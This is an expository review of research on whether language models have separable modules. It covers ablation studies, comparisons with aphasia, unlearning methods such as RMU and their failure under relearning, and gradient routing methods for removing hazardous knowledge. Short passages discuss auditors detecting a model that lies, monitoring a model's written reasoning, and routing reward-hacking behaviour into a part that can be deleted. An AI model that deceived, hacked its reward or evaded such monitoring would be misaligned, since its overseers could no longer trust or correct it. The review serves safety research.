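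The two studies seem to contradict each other on whether language is separate from reasoning. Han and colleagues found that disabling language neurons barely affected reasoning. AlKhamissi and colleagues argue that a model without its language units can't do any task presented in words, because it can't understand the question.

Both findings could be correct. Comparing sentences to made-up words picks out units that help the model read any sentence, including one about arithmetic. Comparing "key" with "keys" picks out neurons that track one grammatical detail, because whatever the model uses to read both versions cancels out. A person with aphasia can look at an equation and solve it, but a text-only model can receive the problem only as text.

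The studies also differ in their models. AlKhamissi and colleagues used models with at most 13 billion parameters and only one benchmark each for reasoning and social inference. They caution that larger models might be more specialised, so it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from the contrast and how much from model size.

*Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2026) compared circuits for formal language tasks, such as grammar, with circuits for functional ones, such as reasoning and recalling facts. It found some separation between the two groups, but the circuits for different formal tasks also had little overlap with each other, which counts against a single language network.

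The overlap in the later study is also low. Its language tasks overlapped by 9.9% on average, which means that two of them typically shared only about 18% of their top neurons. Han and colleagues stress that this overlap is ten times the overlap between language and other domains. That ratio is good evidence of specialisation, but the 82% of top neurons that two language tasks don't share matters more to an engineer who hopes to remove language as one part.

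### Attention heads

Attention heads can have larger effects than small sets of neurons. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, studied six models with between 512 and 1,920 heads each. They switched off random groups of heads, recorded how well the model did each time, and solved

y = Φx + ε

for x, the effect of each head. Here y lists the scores, Φ records which heads were off in each run, and ε is the error. The solution favours explanations in which only a few heads matter. The method needed as few as 100 runs for a model with 1,024 heads, but it assumes that the effects of different heads roughly add up. Heads that cover for one another, like those in GPT-2's name task, break this assumption.

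Zeroing the five most important heads for school mathematics cut accuracy by 60.5 points in one model and 40.6 in another. Average scores on general benchmarks fell by only about a point in each. In the second model, zeroing the same heads also cut accuracy on a separate arithmetic test by 60.2 points, so the effect did not depend on one dataset. For code, the losses ranged from 6.9 points in one model to 49.0 in another.

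Removing these heads gives stronger evidence of causal separability than the small drops from zeroing neurons, but "mathematics heads" may be too broad a name. Two heads accounted for most of the performance loss in the second model. Earlier research found that one tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. Removing them may have stopped the model from collecting the numbers rather than removed its knowledge of arithmetic. Bair and colleagues also report that models did poorly with only the task-specific heads left, which means that much of the necessary processing happens outside those heads.

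Some heads matter to almost every task. Removing one of these "universal heads" lowered a model's scores by 81 points in mathematics, 63 in code and 38 on general benchmarks. The researchers set such heads aside before measuring how specific the others were. This is sensible for finding specialised heads, but the results then describe only the separable part of the network.

The method worked least well on the capability closest to a safety concern, which was hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Bair and colleagues looked for heads whose removal would lower scores on a test of this knowledge. In a model with 8 billion parameters, no method they tried produced a large drop. In two smaller models, removing a single head brought scores close to guessing on both this test and a general knowledge exam. Bair and colleagues suspect that the head handles multiple-choice knowledge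 questions in general. If so, removing it would disrupt the test without necessarily removing the hazardous knowledge.

Removing heads can also cause selective damage even if those heads don't belong to separate modules. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for heads whose removal imitates particular kinds of aphasia. People with Broca's aphasia speak in broken, ungrammatical fragments, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. The researchers trained a classifier on transcripts of patients and healthy speakers, and on machine gibberish. They then zeroed more and more heads until the classifier recognised the intended type of aphasia, and restored every head that wasn't needed to produce that result.

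The search succeeded in 38 of 42 combinations of model, speaking task and target, and experts agreed with the classifier on 90% of the damaged models' answers. But the sets of heads for different types of aphasia overlapped substantially, and the paper calls the functions "densely entangled". A search that stops as soon as the output looks right can show that removing some set of heads has the desired effect, but not that an intact model handles grammar or meaning in those heads.

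Both kinds of aphasia are disorders of language, so this overlap is within one domain and doesn't contradict the evidence for separate domains. In models, language may be fairly separate from arithmetic while grammar and meaning are mixed.

### Whole weight matrices

The coarser parts of a model correspond least to human abilities. In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) treated whole weight matrices as the modules of three models with about 7 billion parameters. They asked ChatGPT to list the cognitive skills that questions in 174 datasets required. They then pruned each model separately for each dataset to see which matrices mattered most, and used the results to link skills to matrices.

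Skills that relied on similar matrices formed groups, but these groups did not match standard categories such as memory or social cognition. The matrices also formed groups, each with its own mixture of skills. The researchers then retrained only the matrices associated with a given set of skills. This changed the weights more than retraining randomly chosen matrices did, but it gave no clear advantage in accuracy, and retraining the whole model worked best.

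The mismatch is only weak evidence against specialised neurons. A single matrix contains millions of weights, and Han and colleagues found that neurons for different domains lie side by side in the same layers. A method that can't distinguish neurons within a matrix would miss that division. The skill labels are also imprecise, because one question may need reasoning, memory and language all at once. The retraining result concerns where a model can improve, which may not be where it currently carries out a skill. But it is a reason to doubt that further training can be confined to one module, since Bhandari and colleagues found that models could learn about as well through randomly chosen parts.

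### Do brains and models converge on modularity?

Han and colleagues compare their result to convergent evolution. Bats and birds evolved wings separately, which suggests that wings are a good solution for flight. Similarly, if brains and language models both develop modules despite very different origins, modularity may be a general feature of intelligent systems.

Their best-supported conclusion is that specialisation doesn't depend on a brain's need to save energy. Training doesn't penalise a language model for having many active neurons, yet specialised neurons still appear. This weakens the objection that Ngo's analogy fails because artificial networks lack the physical pressures that shape brains.

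The researchers suggest interference as an alternative cause. A model that reads a detective story may need to follow the grammar, the suspects' motives and the path of a bullet at the same time. Separate neurons would keep these computations from disturbing one another and let the model learn one without overwriting another. The idea is plausible, but their experiments don't test it because they don't vary interference. Separate subspaces could provide similar protection without specialised neurons, as in the tanh networks that Saha and colleagues studied.

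The comparison with wings also makes the evidence look more independent than it is. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and people write differently about feelings, falling objects and sums, so the models may learn some of the brain's divisions from that text. The six models aren't independent of each other either, because all are transformers trained on large collections of human text.

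Similar behaviour after damage is even weaker evidence of similar parts. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, added random noise to the weights of a model that names pictures and compared its answers with those of 88 people with aphasia. For six of eight kinds of response, the model and the patients tended to give that response to the same pictures, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.50. The researchers had predicted the two exceptions, which involve speech sounds, because the model has no step that assembles sounds into words. The agreement on the other six appeared even though the researchers spread the noise over many units in a layer and did not choose a module to damage. It probably arises because the model and the patients both have to choose between words with similar meanings.

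Brains and language models seem to share some broad divisions of labour. In both, tasks of the same kind tend to use the same parts, and damage to those parts can impair those tasks more than others. This supports functional specialisation with partial causal separability. The evidence for separability is strong for some abilities, such as arithmetic, and weak for social reasoning.

The agreement doesn't extend to the stronger senses of modularity. The neurons for all four domains are mixed together in the same layers and can use the same residual stream, so the results give no reason to think any group is encapsulated. Han and colleagues tested finished models on short problems with fixed formats. They did not examine whether the same neurons keep their roles in long conversations and after further training, which a stable functional boundary would require.

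## What does unlearning require beyond a successful ablation?

An ablation succeeds if the model fails at the chosen task but can still do others. Unlearning must remove the knowledge in one set of data, called the forget set, while keeping the model's performance on another, called the retain set. It has to meet a higher standard than ablation because people may later question the model in ways nobody tested, or train it further. The capability must therefore be gone from every part of the network, including any backups, and must not return after a little more training.

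For unlearning, the capability being removed must be causally separable from the others throughout the network, and the functional boundary between them must hold under further training. This stability matters most for models with public weights, because anyone can fine-tune them (train them further on new data).

### Comparison with a model that never learned it

The usual standard is a model trained from scratch without the forget set. Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Routing for Unlearning*, write the training procedure as A and all the training data outside the forget set as D_r. The comparison model has the weights

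θ_retrained = A(D_r),

and an unlearning method succeeds to the extent that its result matches this model. Retraining a large model for every removal would cost too much, but researchers can train comparison models at small sizes.

Two models can behave alike although only one of them still contains the knowledge. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, therefore define removal by what the weights contain. They consider questions that nobody could answer from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the correct answer, θ the weights after ordinary training and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The method has removed the fact if

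I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the right answer had been 1949, the final weights would not have differed in any predictable way.

Nobody can compute this for a real network, so researchers use relearning tests, in which they train the altered model on a little forget data and see how quickly the capability returns. A fast return suggests that the knowledge was still there, but *Selective modularity* raises the objection that fine-tuning might have taught the model something new. Deeb and Roger add that the number of training steps means little without a baseline. If the altered model relearns much faster than a model that never trained on the forget set, it probably still contains some of the knowledge.

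### How a selective removal can leave the knowledge in place

Deeb and Roger demonstrate the problem using a model they built to hide knowledge in a known place. They generated random names and birthdays and trained only the first half of a language model's layers on them, until the model answered 98% of questions about the birthdays correctly. They then froze that half and trained the second half to lose some of the birthdays and keep others. Afterward, accuracy was 35% on the birthdays the model was supposed to lose and 82% on the rest.

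This is a good result for an ablation, because the targeted ability dropped close to the 25% expected from guessing while a nearly identical ability mostly survived. But the weights that stored the birthdays had not changed. After being retrained on some of the lost birthdays, the model quickly reached 83% accuracy on others that were not in the retraining data.

An ablation can mislead in the same way, because it shows only that the model can't currently produce an answer through the damaged route. The knowledge may survive in earlier layers or in a dormant backup, and further training can build a new route to it. One new route can serve many facts, which would explain why retraining on some birthdays brought back the others. Similarly, patients with brain lesions often regain part of a lost ability.

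### Unlearning after training

The best-known method for removing hazardous knowledge from a finished model is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it along with a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for knowledge useful in making weapons. RMU changes the weights of a few layers so that hazardous text produces useless activations. Let h(x) be the new model's activations at a chosen layer, h₀(x) the original model's, u a fixed random direction and c a large number. Training minimises

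average of ‖h(x) − cu‖² over forget text + α × average of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² over retain text.

The first term pushes the activations for all hazardous text towards the same meaningless pattern. The second keeps the activations for other text as they were, and α sets the balance between them. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) reports that RMU can lower scores on the biology questions without greatly lowering scores on a general knowledge exam. So RMU is selective, but the formula doesn't penalise the network for keeping the knowledge in its weights.

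Deeb and Roger tested whether it does. They divided the forget set into two groups of facts, T and V, chosen so that knowing the facts in T would not help anyone guess those in V. After applying an unlearning method to both groups, they retrained the model on T and tested it on V. The retraining never included V, so any recovered answers had to come from the model's own weights. They used 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing, and calculated

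recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining.

The forget sets included dates of twentieth-century events, exam questions from unrelated subjects, and the hazardous-knowledge questions with overlapping ones removed. The model had learned this knowledge in its original training. The recovery rate for it was at least 88% with all three methods tested, which were RMU, training the model away from the correct text, and training it on wrong answers.

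The recovery rate makes the unlearning methods look slightly worse than they are, because guessing alone scores 25%. If the original model scores 70%, a model that had lost all the knowledge would still have a recovery rate of 36% from guessing. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%, which is 81% of the original model's advantage over guessing, so most of the knowledge would still be recovered.

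Unlearning can leave knowledge in a model even when it is strong enough to damage the model's other abilities. On questions about dates, Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, yet retraining still restored much of the forgotten knowledge.

The results differed for random birthdays that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods. Facts that a model has only just learned may be easier to remove, so an unlearning method that works on them may fail on older knowledge. The birthdays also made it possible to check whether training on the facts in T helps a model guess those in V. A model that had never learned any of the birthdays scored only 31% on V after training on T, so the facts in T helped very little.

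The test can miss hidden knowledge, because retraining on T might not uncover V if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network. A high recovery rate is therefore strong evidence that removal failed, while a low one is weaker evidence that it worked. The test also suits facts better than skills such as coding, Deeb and Roger's example, because practice on any set of problems would help with the others.

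### Does it help to know where the knowledge is?

These methods might fail because they act in the wrong place. If so, finding where a model stores a fact should make the fact easier to change. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this with a technique called causal tracing. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model assigned "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" lowered this to 0.001. The researchers then copied activations from the undisturbed run into a few layers of the noisy run and measured

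tracing effect = probability of "Seattle" with the copied activations − probability without them.

In one study, researchers took 652 facts that a 6-billion-parameter model had learned and edited the weights of different layers to replace each fact with a false one. The edits did not work better in layers with a larger tracing effect, even though those layers seem to carry the fact. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. Tracing was almost as uninformative when the researchers tried to erase facts instead.

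Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." If so, an edit to one layer may override a fact stored in another. This helps with correcting a model's answer, but it is a problem for unlearning because the original fact may still be there. They measured only the model's outputs, so even their successful edits don't show that anything was removed from the weights. Their evidence covers short factual prompts and whole layers, and a finer search could do better.

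Recent methods search more finely. Prenkaj and colleagues describe one that separates neurons specific to the forget set from those shared with other knowledge, and retrains only the specific ones. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU and similar methods for disturbing activations regardless of which features they carry, even though different kinds of knowledge occupy overlapping subspaces.

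In their own method, Causal Routing for Unlearning, Prenkaj and colleagues run the forget set through the model once and look at the residual stream after each of the last few layers. They select the positions in it whose values vary most from one example to the next. They then attach a small network, called a router, to each of these layers. For every token, the router multiplies each selected value by a gate between 0 and 1. Training minimises

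mean gate on forget text + λ(mean gate on retain text − 1)²,

averaged over the layers, so the gates learn to close for forget text and open for other text. In one test they averaged between 0.01 and 0.06 on forget text and between 0.79 and 0.85 on retain text.

On one benchmark, a statistical test did not distinguish the gated model from one trained without the forget set. On another, adversarial questions recovered 5% of the target knowledge, compared with 25% with the best competing method. Prenkaj and colleagues conclude that the knowledge is gone and not just harder to reach.

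That conclusion can't be right, because the method never changes the original weights. Anyone who can delete the gates gets the original model back without retraining, so by Deeb and Roger's definition the method removes nothing. It could still be useful to a company that keeps its weights private.

The method's success also doesn't show that the selected positions hold the forgotten knowledge. The training formula depends only on average gate values, and Prenkaj and colleagues point out that two routers can satisfy it equally well while suppressing different positions. The router is selective mainly because it recognises the topic of the text. The search for neurons limits where the router can act, which keeps the method's computation low.

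### Building the boundary in during training

Engineers can decide before training where in a network a capability will go, instead of searching for it afterwards. During training, an algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the network's error on a piece of text, then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced a way to control which weights each piece of data adjusts. They give each piece a mask, usually made of ones and zeros, that lets some parts of the network learn from it and blocks others.

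*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). The method reserves a few units and one attention head in each layer for the topic to be removed, and treats the training text in three ways.

| Training text | Active during prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as forget | Whole network | Reserved weights only |
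| Labelled as retain | Everything except the reserved weights | All other weights |
| Unlabelled | Whole network | All weights |

The mask on learning keeps labelled forget text from changing the rest of the network. Switching off the reserved weights during training on retain text teaches the rest of the network to work without them. After training, the engineer sets the reserved weights to zero. This zero ablation avoids the usual problem of unnatural activity because the network has already trained with those weights off.

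The researchers tested SGTM by removing biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. They compared SGTM with data filtering, which leaves the forget data out of training. A weak filter removed articles labelled as biology, and a strict filter also removed those on medicine, chemistry and earth science. For the relearning test, they trained each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology articles as well as a model trained on all of Wikipedia.

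The compute penalty in the table is how much less computation an ordinary model would have needed to reach the same performance. It should be high for biology, the knowledge being removed, and low for everything else. A negative penalty means the model did better than the ordinary one.

| Method | Biology tokens needed to relearn | Penalty on biology | Penalty on related subjects | Penalty on general subjects |
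|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million | – | – | – |
| Weak filter | 85 million | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 92 million | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 92 million | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Undoing SGTM took 92 million tokens of biology text, seven times as much as undoing RMU and about as much as undoing filtering. That is two thirds of the biology text in the Wikipedia data, which came to about 137 million tokens. The model had to learn biology almost from the beginning.

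A model that is worse at everything might also relearn slowly. To check this, Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general performance was about the same as SGTM's. SGTM took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered model, but it improved faster at first. To the researchers, this faster start suggests that the ablation removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

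SGTM did noticeably worse than the weakly filtered model on medicine, chemistry and earth science, which were in the retain set, though it did better than the strictly filtered one. Isolation also limited what the reserved weights could learn. Before the ablation, the model was already poor at biology, with a penalty of 85%. A version that shared more weights between topics had a penalty of 30% before the ablation, but its penalty after the ablation was also lower, at 88%. An engineer who wants one model that is good at biology for trusted users and bad at it for everyone else has to compromise between the two.

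### Absorption

SGTM's main advantage over filtering appears when the labels are wrong. If a filter misses a biology article, the whole network learns from it. With gradient routing, much of what the network learns from an unlabelled article still ends up in the reserved weights, which researchers call absorption.

The explanation proposed in *Selective modularity* is that labelled examples first create features in the reserved weights useful for the whole topic. Those features then help predict unlabelled text on the same topic, which reduces the error on that text, so training does less to build the same features in the rest of the network. In one experiment, researchers routed only the token "California" to one place in the residual stream, and features related to other US states appeared there too.

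Shilov and colleagues measured the effect in a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget set. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the ablation, the model was as bad at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on all the English stories and only 965,000 tokens of Spanish. By this measure, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network, whereas with filtering all of it would have, by definition. Leakage also fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, although even the largest is tiny by current standards.

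Shilov and colleagues also measured how much each kind of text changed each group of weights without masks. Spanish text mainly changed the reserved weights, as expected from absorption. But both languages changed the other weights by similar amounts, which seems inconsistent with so little leakage. The researchers suspect that the direction of the changes matters as well as their size, so the mechanism is only partly understood.

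Absorption would be useful because accurate labels are hard to get. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier that finds 98% of hazardous biology text, but only 44% of the text it flags is hazardous. Filtering with it would discard more than 8% of the training data.

### A shared core with removable modules

SGTM removes one topic. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extend the idea to several topics that an engineer can switch on or off separately. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), gives each feed-forward layer a large core and several small auxiliary modules. The layer's output is

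h_out = Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in),

where E₁ is the core, the other Eᵢ are the auxiliary modules, and mᵢ is 1 if a part is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. To remove a topic, the engineer turns its module off.

Two settings control how separate the modules become. The first, auxiliary spread, applies when the network trains on text from a special topic. The core and the topic's module are both active, and the module always learns, but the core learns only with probability p_as. The second, core robustness, applies to general text. With probability p_cr, the network also turns on a randomly chosen module, so that the core learns to work both with and without modules.

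Roland and colleagues measure performance by a compute ratio, the share of an ordinary model's training compute that would have been enough to reach the same error. In tests on short stories, raising auxiliary spread from 0 to 1 raised the ratio for retained topics from 0.88 to 1.04. But it also raised the ratio for removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89, or 0.97 after relearning. Turning off a topic's module removed less when the core had learned more about that topic.

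Core robustness worked best at moderate values. At 0, the core had a ratio of 0.98 on general stories when run alone, but 0.87 with a module on, because the modules had never trained on general text. At 1, a module was always on during training, so the core came to depend on it, and turning all modules off lowered the core's ratio to 0.79. The damage an ablation does can therefore depend heavily on how the network was trained.

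For their main comparison on stories, the researchers used a 26-million-parameter model, set auxiliary spread to 0.3 and core robustness to 0.5, and made four of the 48 story topics removable. They compared GRAM with filtering, which needed a separate model for each combination of topics, and with MaxEnt, which trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible on the forget set.

| Method | General stories | Retained auxiliary topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after relearning |
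|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

One GRAM model nearly matched five filtered models, while relearning almost completely reversed MaxEnt's unlearning. In one example, researchers gave the model the start of a story about a boy who hears a strange whirring outside his house. In the model's continuation, the boy found a small glowing alien when the module for alien encounters was on, and tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

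Roland and colleagues then trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters on web pages, code and scientific papers, with removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering at every size. With both methods, the larger the model, the further it was behind an ordinary model on the removed topics, and the less of that gap relearning closed.

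The results for relearning at larger sizes are weaker evidence than they seem. Roland and colleagues used about half a million tokens from each removed topic at every size, while the training data grew with the model. By my calculation from the data sizes they report, that is about 22% of a topic's data for the smallest model but only 0.2% for the largest. So relearning would be less effective for larger models even if the separation were no better. They acknowledge this and expect that an attacker with much more data could partly restore a capability even in a filtered model. The comparison between GRAM and filtering is still fair, because they used the same test for both.

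When only half of the training data was labeled, filtering did worse than GRAM, with a ratio for removed topics of 0.85 compared with 0.60. Roland and colleagues attribute the difference to absorption but have not tested that explanation directly.

The researchers also built in a boundary without GRAM, by training a core on general text alone, freezing it, and then training a small add-on for each special topic. When the labels were complete, this method removed a topic about as well as GRAM did, although performance usually fell when several add-ons were active at once. Both methods limit how much the core learns about the removable topics.

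### Can dual-use knowledge be separated at all?

Filtering left the ratio for removed story topics well above zero. A model trained without stories about aliens could still predict them fairly well, because they share most of their language with other stories. *Selective modularity* calls capabilities entangled when learning one is intrinsically linked to learning another. Its example is an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs the image from that code. After training only on handwritten digits 0 to 4, the network could also reconstruct digits 5 to 9 accurately.

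This exposes a weakness in the usual standard for unlearning, which is to match a model that never trained on the data being removed. Suppose an engineer wants to remove the ability to reconstruct the digits 5 to 9. The comparison model can reconstruct them without having trained on them, so an unlearning method could match it perfectly and leave the ability in place. That would satisfy someone who wants a company to delete their personal data, but not someone who wants a model to be incapable of helping with a weapon. For safety, engineers also need to check what the comparison model can do.

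Dual-use knowledge, which has both beneficial and harmful applications, raises the same difficulty. Virology relies on genetics and molecular biology, which much of ordinary biology also uses. Roland and colleagues note that the knowledge needed to make vaccines overlaps with that needed to make biological weapons, and accept that it may sometimes be impossible to separate the two cleanly with any method.

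There are reasons to expect partial separation. Filtering left larger models further behind on the removed topics than it left smaller ones. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general language from specialist text, while larger ones learn more about the subject itself. *Selective modularity* notes that human expertise can also be surprisingly narrow, giving the example of a pure mathematician who struggles to learn a programming language.

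A model without the specialist knowledge might still work it out from what it does know, or a user might supply it in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to be vulnerable to users who supply it, and treat the method as one safeguard among several. *Selective modularity* argues that having to derive harmful information still makes a model less effective and easier to monitor. That seems right for current monitoring methods if the model has to write out its reasoning, but it is a much weaker assurance than the model being unable to produce the information.

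Both SGTM and GRAM also measure how well a model predicts text, not whether it can carry out a dangerous task. The evidence is stronger for separating specialist facts and vocabulary than for separating the general skills that make those facts useful. I expect a model would lose much of its detailed knowledge of virology before it lost the ability to reason about a virology paper in its prompt.

Deception, one of the traits Ngo hoped to prune, is harder still. An engineer can label a paper as virology, but whether a sentence is honest depends partly on what the model believes. *Selective modularity* suggests training a model to exploit flaws in its reward, routing what it learns to one part of the network, and deleting that part. If absorption works for behaviour as it does for Spanish, related misbehaviour might collect in the same part. The agenda proposes this as a project rather than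 reporting it as a result, and it resembles Ngo's speculative idea of deliberately concentrating misbehaviour in a removable module.

### Imposed structure and the evidence from brains

SGTM and GRAM work because engineers chose the parts in advance and controlled what each part learned. Neither method assumes that networks divide themselves up as brains do. The biology knowledge that SGTM removes would be just as hard to relearn if brains had no separable functions, and RMU's removals would not last even if brains were perfectly modular. Evidence from brains therefore does not count for or against these methods, and engineers can test them directly by measuring how easily a network relearns what was removed.

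The results give some reason to doubt Ngo's hope that ordinary training will produce modules clean enough to prune. *Selective modularity* argues that if researchers struggle to separate features even when they try to, such separation is unlikely to arise by chance. SGTM imposed a boundary from the start of training, and the model still lost some performance on subjects close to biology. An engineer who searches an ordinary network for a removable biology module should expect a worse trade-off between removing biology and preserving other knowledge.

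## What kind of parts does interpretability need?

Interpretability researchers want to know how a network works, which an engineer doesn't need to know to delete its reserved part, as in SGTM. Many of these researchers divide a network into parts and label each one, for example "this neuron responds to dates". They can check a label on only a small sample of inputs, but the explanation is useful mainly for the inputs they haven't checked. The explanation therefore needs a stable functional boundary, with parts that keep the same roles on those inputs.

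Labels often fail this requirement. In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, an early language model. Sentences from one dataset could suggest a clear concept for a neuron, while sentences from another suggested a different, equally clear one. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes similar trouble with combinations of neurons. A combination that researchers took to mean "God" might activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to religion.

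Such errors are most dangerous when someone relies on a part being inactive. Suppose an auditor finds a part that is active whenever a model lies in short test stories but stays inactive throughout a long programming task. The model may have been honest during the task, or its lies there may depend on other parts. The auditor can rule out the second explanation only if the part has the same role in both settings.

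### Explaining the whole network or predicting one thing

Researchers disagree about whether understanding a network requires dividing it into parts. Anthropic (2023) described the aim of mechanistic interpretability as breaking a network into components that are easier to understand than the whole, and called finding the correct components the first step. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread) describes the most ambitious form of this aim as reading a network like a computer program, with a description that holds in every context.

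On the pragmatic view, an explanation only has to let people predict or change what the network does. Defenders of subspace interventions took this position in the dispute about dormant pathways, arguing in part that their method still lets people predict and manipulate the model.

The pragmatic view is enough for several safety uses. The least demanding is reading one variable, such as whether a model represents a statement as true. This requires a direction in the model's activity that tracks the variable on the inputs where people will use the reading. The rest of the network can stay unlabelled. The model need not use that direction itself, though a direction it doesn't use seems more likely to stop tracking the variable when circumstances change. Monitoring requires the direction to track the variable for longer, and an operator can keep measuring the error rate.

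Wrong labels are even less of a problem in auditing, because an auditor can treat a label as a clue and then test the model's behaviour. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

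Showing that a model has no dangerous mechanism is much harder, because the mechanism could be in any part that is unlabeled or mislabeled. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, makes this objection to recent optimism about neurons. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he argues that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does but still find it hard to guarantee a complete picture.

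Some researchers have moved towards the less demanding uses. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's team used to concentrate on decomposing models fully, but now gives more attention to catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and to tracing the causes of incidents. This shift suggests that useful work is possible without a complete list of parts, though it doesn't refute the ambitious programme.

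### One network with many explanations

Even a thorough analysis may not settle what the parts are. Consider a network that decides whether two inputs, A and B, differ. It has four hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, A − B), h₂ = max(0, B − A), h₃ = A + B, h₄ = max(0, A + B − 1).

Its output is y = ½(h₁ + h₂) + ½h₃ − h₄, and it answers "different" when y is above 0.25.

| A, B | h₁ and h₂ alone | h₃ and h₄ alone | Whole network |
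|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 or 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3, 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

Units h₁ and h₂ detect "A without B" and "B without A". Units h₃ and h₄ detect "at least one" and "both". When the inputs are 0s and 1s, either pair alone gives every correct answer. Two analysts could therefore each report a perfect circuit yet disagree about where the computation happens and how it works. The disagreement matters on new inputs, where neither pair always matches the network. For 2 and 1, the first pair alone outputs "different" but the network does not. For 3 and 0, the network outputs "different" but the second pair alone does not.

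One unit can also have two labels. Since h₃ is 0, 1 or 2, an analyst treating it as on or off could put the cutoff at 0.5 and label it "at least one", or at 1.5 and label it "both". Either label fits how the four units together produce the answers for inputs of 0s and 1s.

Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data can determine a single set of parameter values. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, applied this idea to explanations. They trained a network to tell whether two binary inputs differ, a task known as XOR. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, which made it small enough for them to list every possible circuit.

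Eighty-five circuits did the task perfectly when run alone. On average, there were 535.8 ways to label a circuit's units as logic gates that fitted the units' activity, which makes about 45,500 explanations in all.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for places where the network might implement it. To test each placement, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the matching change in the network, and checked whether both gave the same answer. They tried the two algorithms from the example above, and both passed perfectly, in a total of 159 placements.

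Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they differ in location or algorithm. Some of the 85 circuits may therefore differ only by a connection that hardly matters, and the totals probably overstate the number of substantially different explanations. But the two algorithms are clearly different explanations, and the test gave no basis for choosing between them.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. Language models are far larger than these networks and perform far more tasks, so it is hard to say which effect would be stronger. In a network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained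 3,209 valid circuits.

Someone who holds the pragmatic view can accept several explanations if they all predict well. Méloux and colleagues treat this as a legitimate option. It is harder to accept in safety work, where the important predictions are about untested inputs, because explanations that agree on every tested input can disagree on those.

Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter test that requires a reason for everything an explanation leaves out. In the example, removing h₃ and h₄ doesn't change any answer when the inputs are 0s and 1s, but it lowers y from 1 to 0.5 when the two inputs differ. An analyst who looked at y as well as the answer would notice that something was missing.

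### Clusters that split when the analyst asks for more

Another way to find parts is to let a program group neurons that are active together. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, did this for three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Their method sorts neurons and pieces of text at the same time, so that each module consists of some neurons and the texts that strongly activate them. It searches for the division with the highest score

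L = ξ × B, where B = K / Σ 1/(|Uₖ||Sₖ|).

Here ξ is the average activity of neurons on the texts in their own module, K is the number of modules, and |Uₖ| and |Sₖ| are the numbers of neurons and texts in module k. B is high when no module is tiny.

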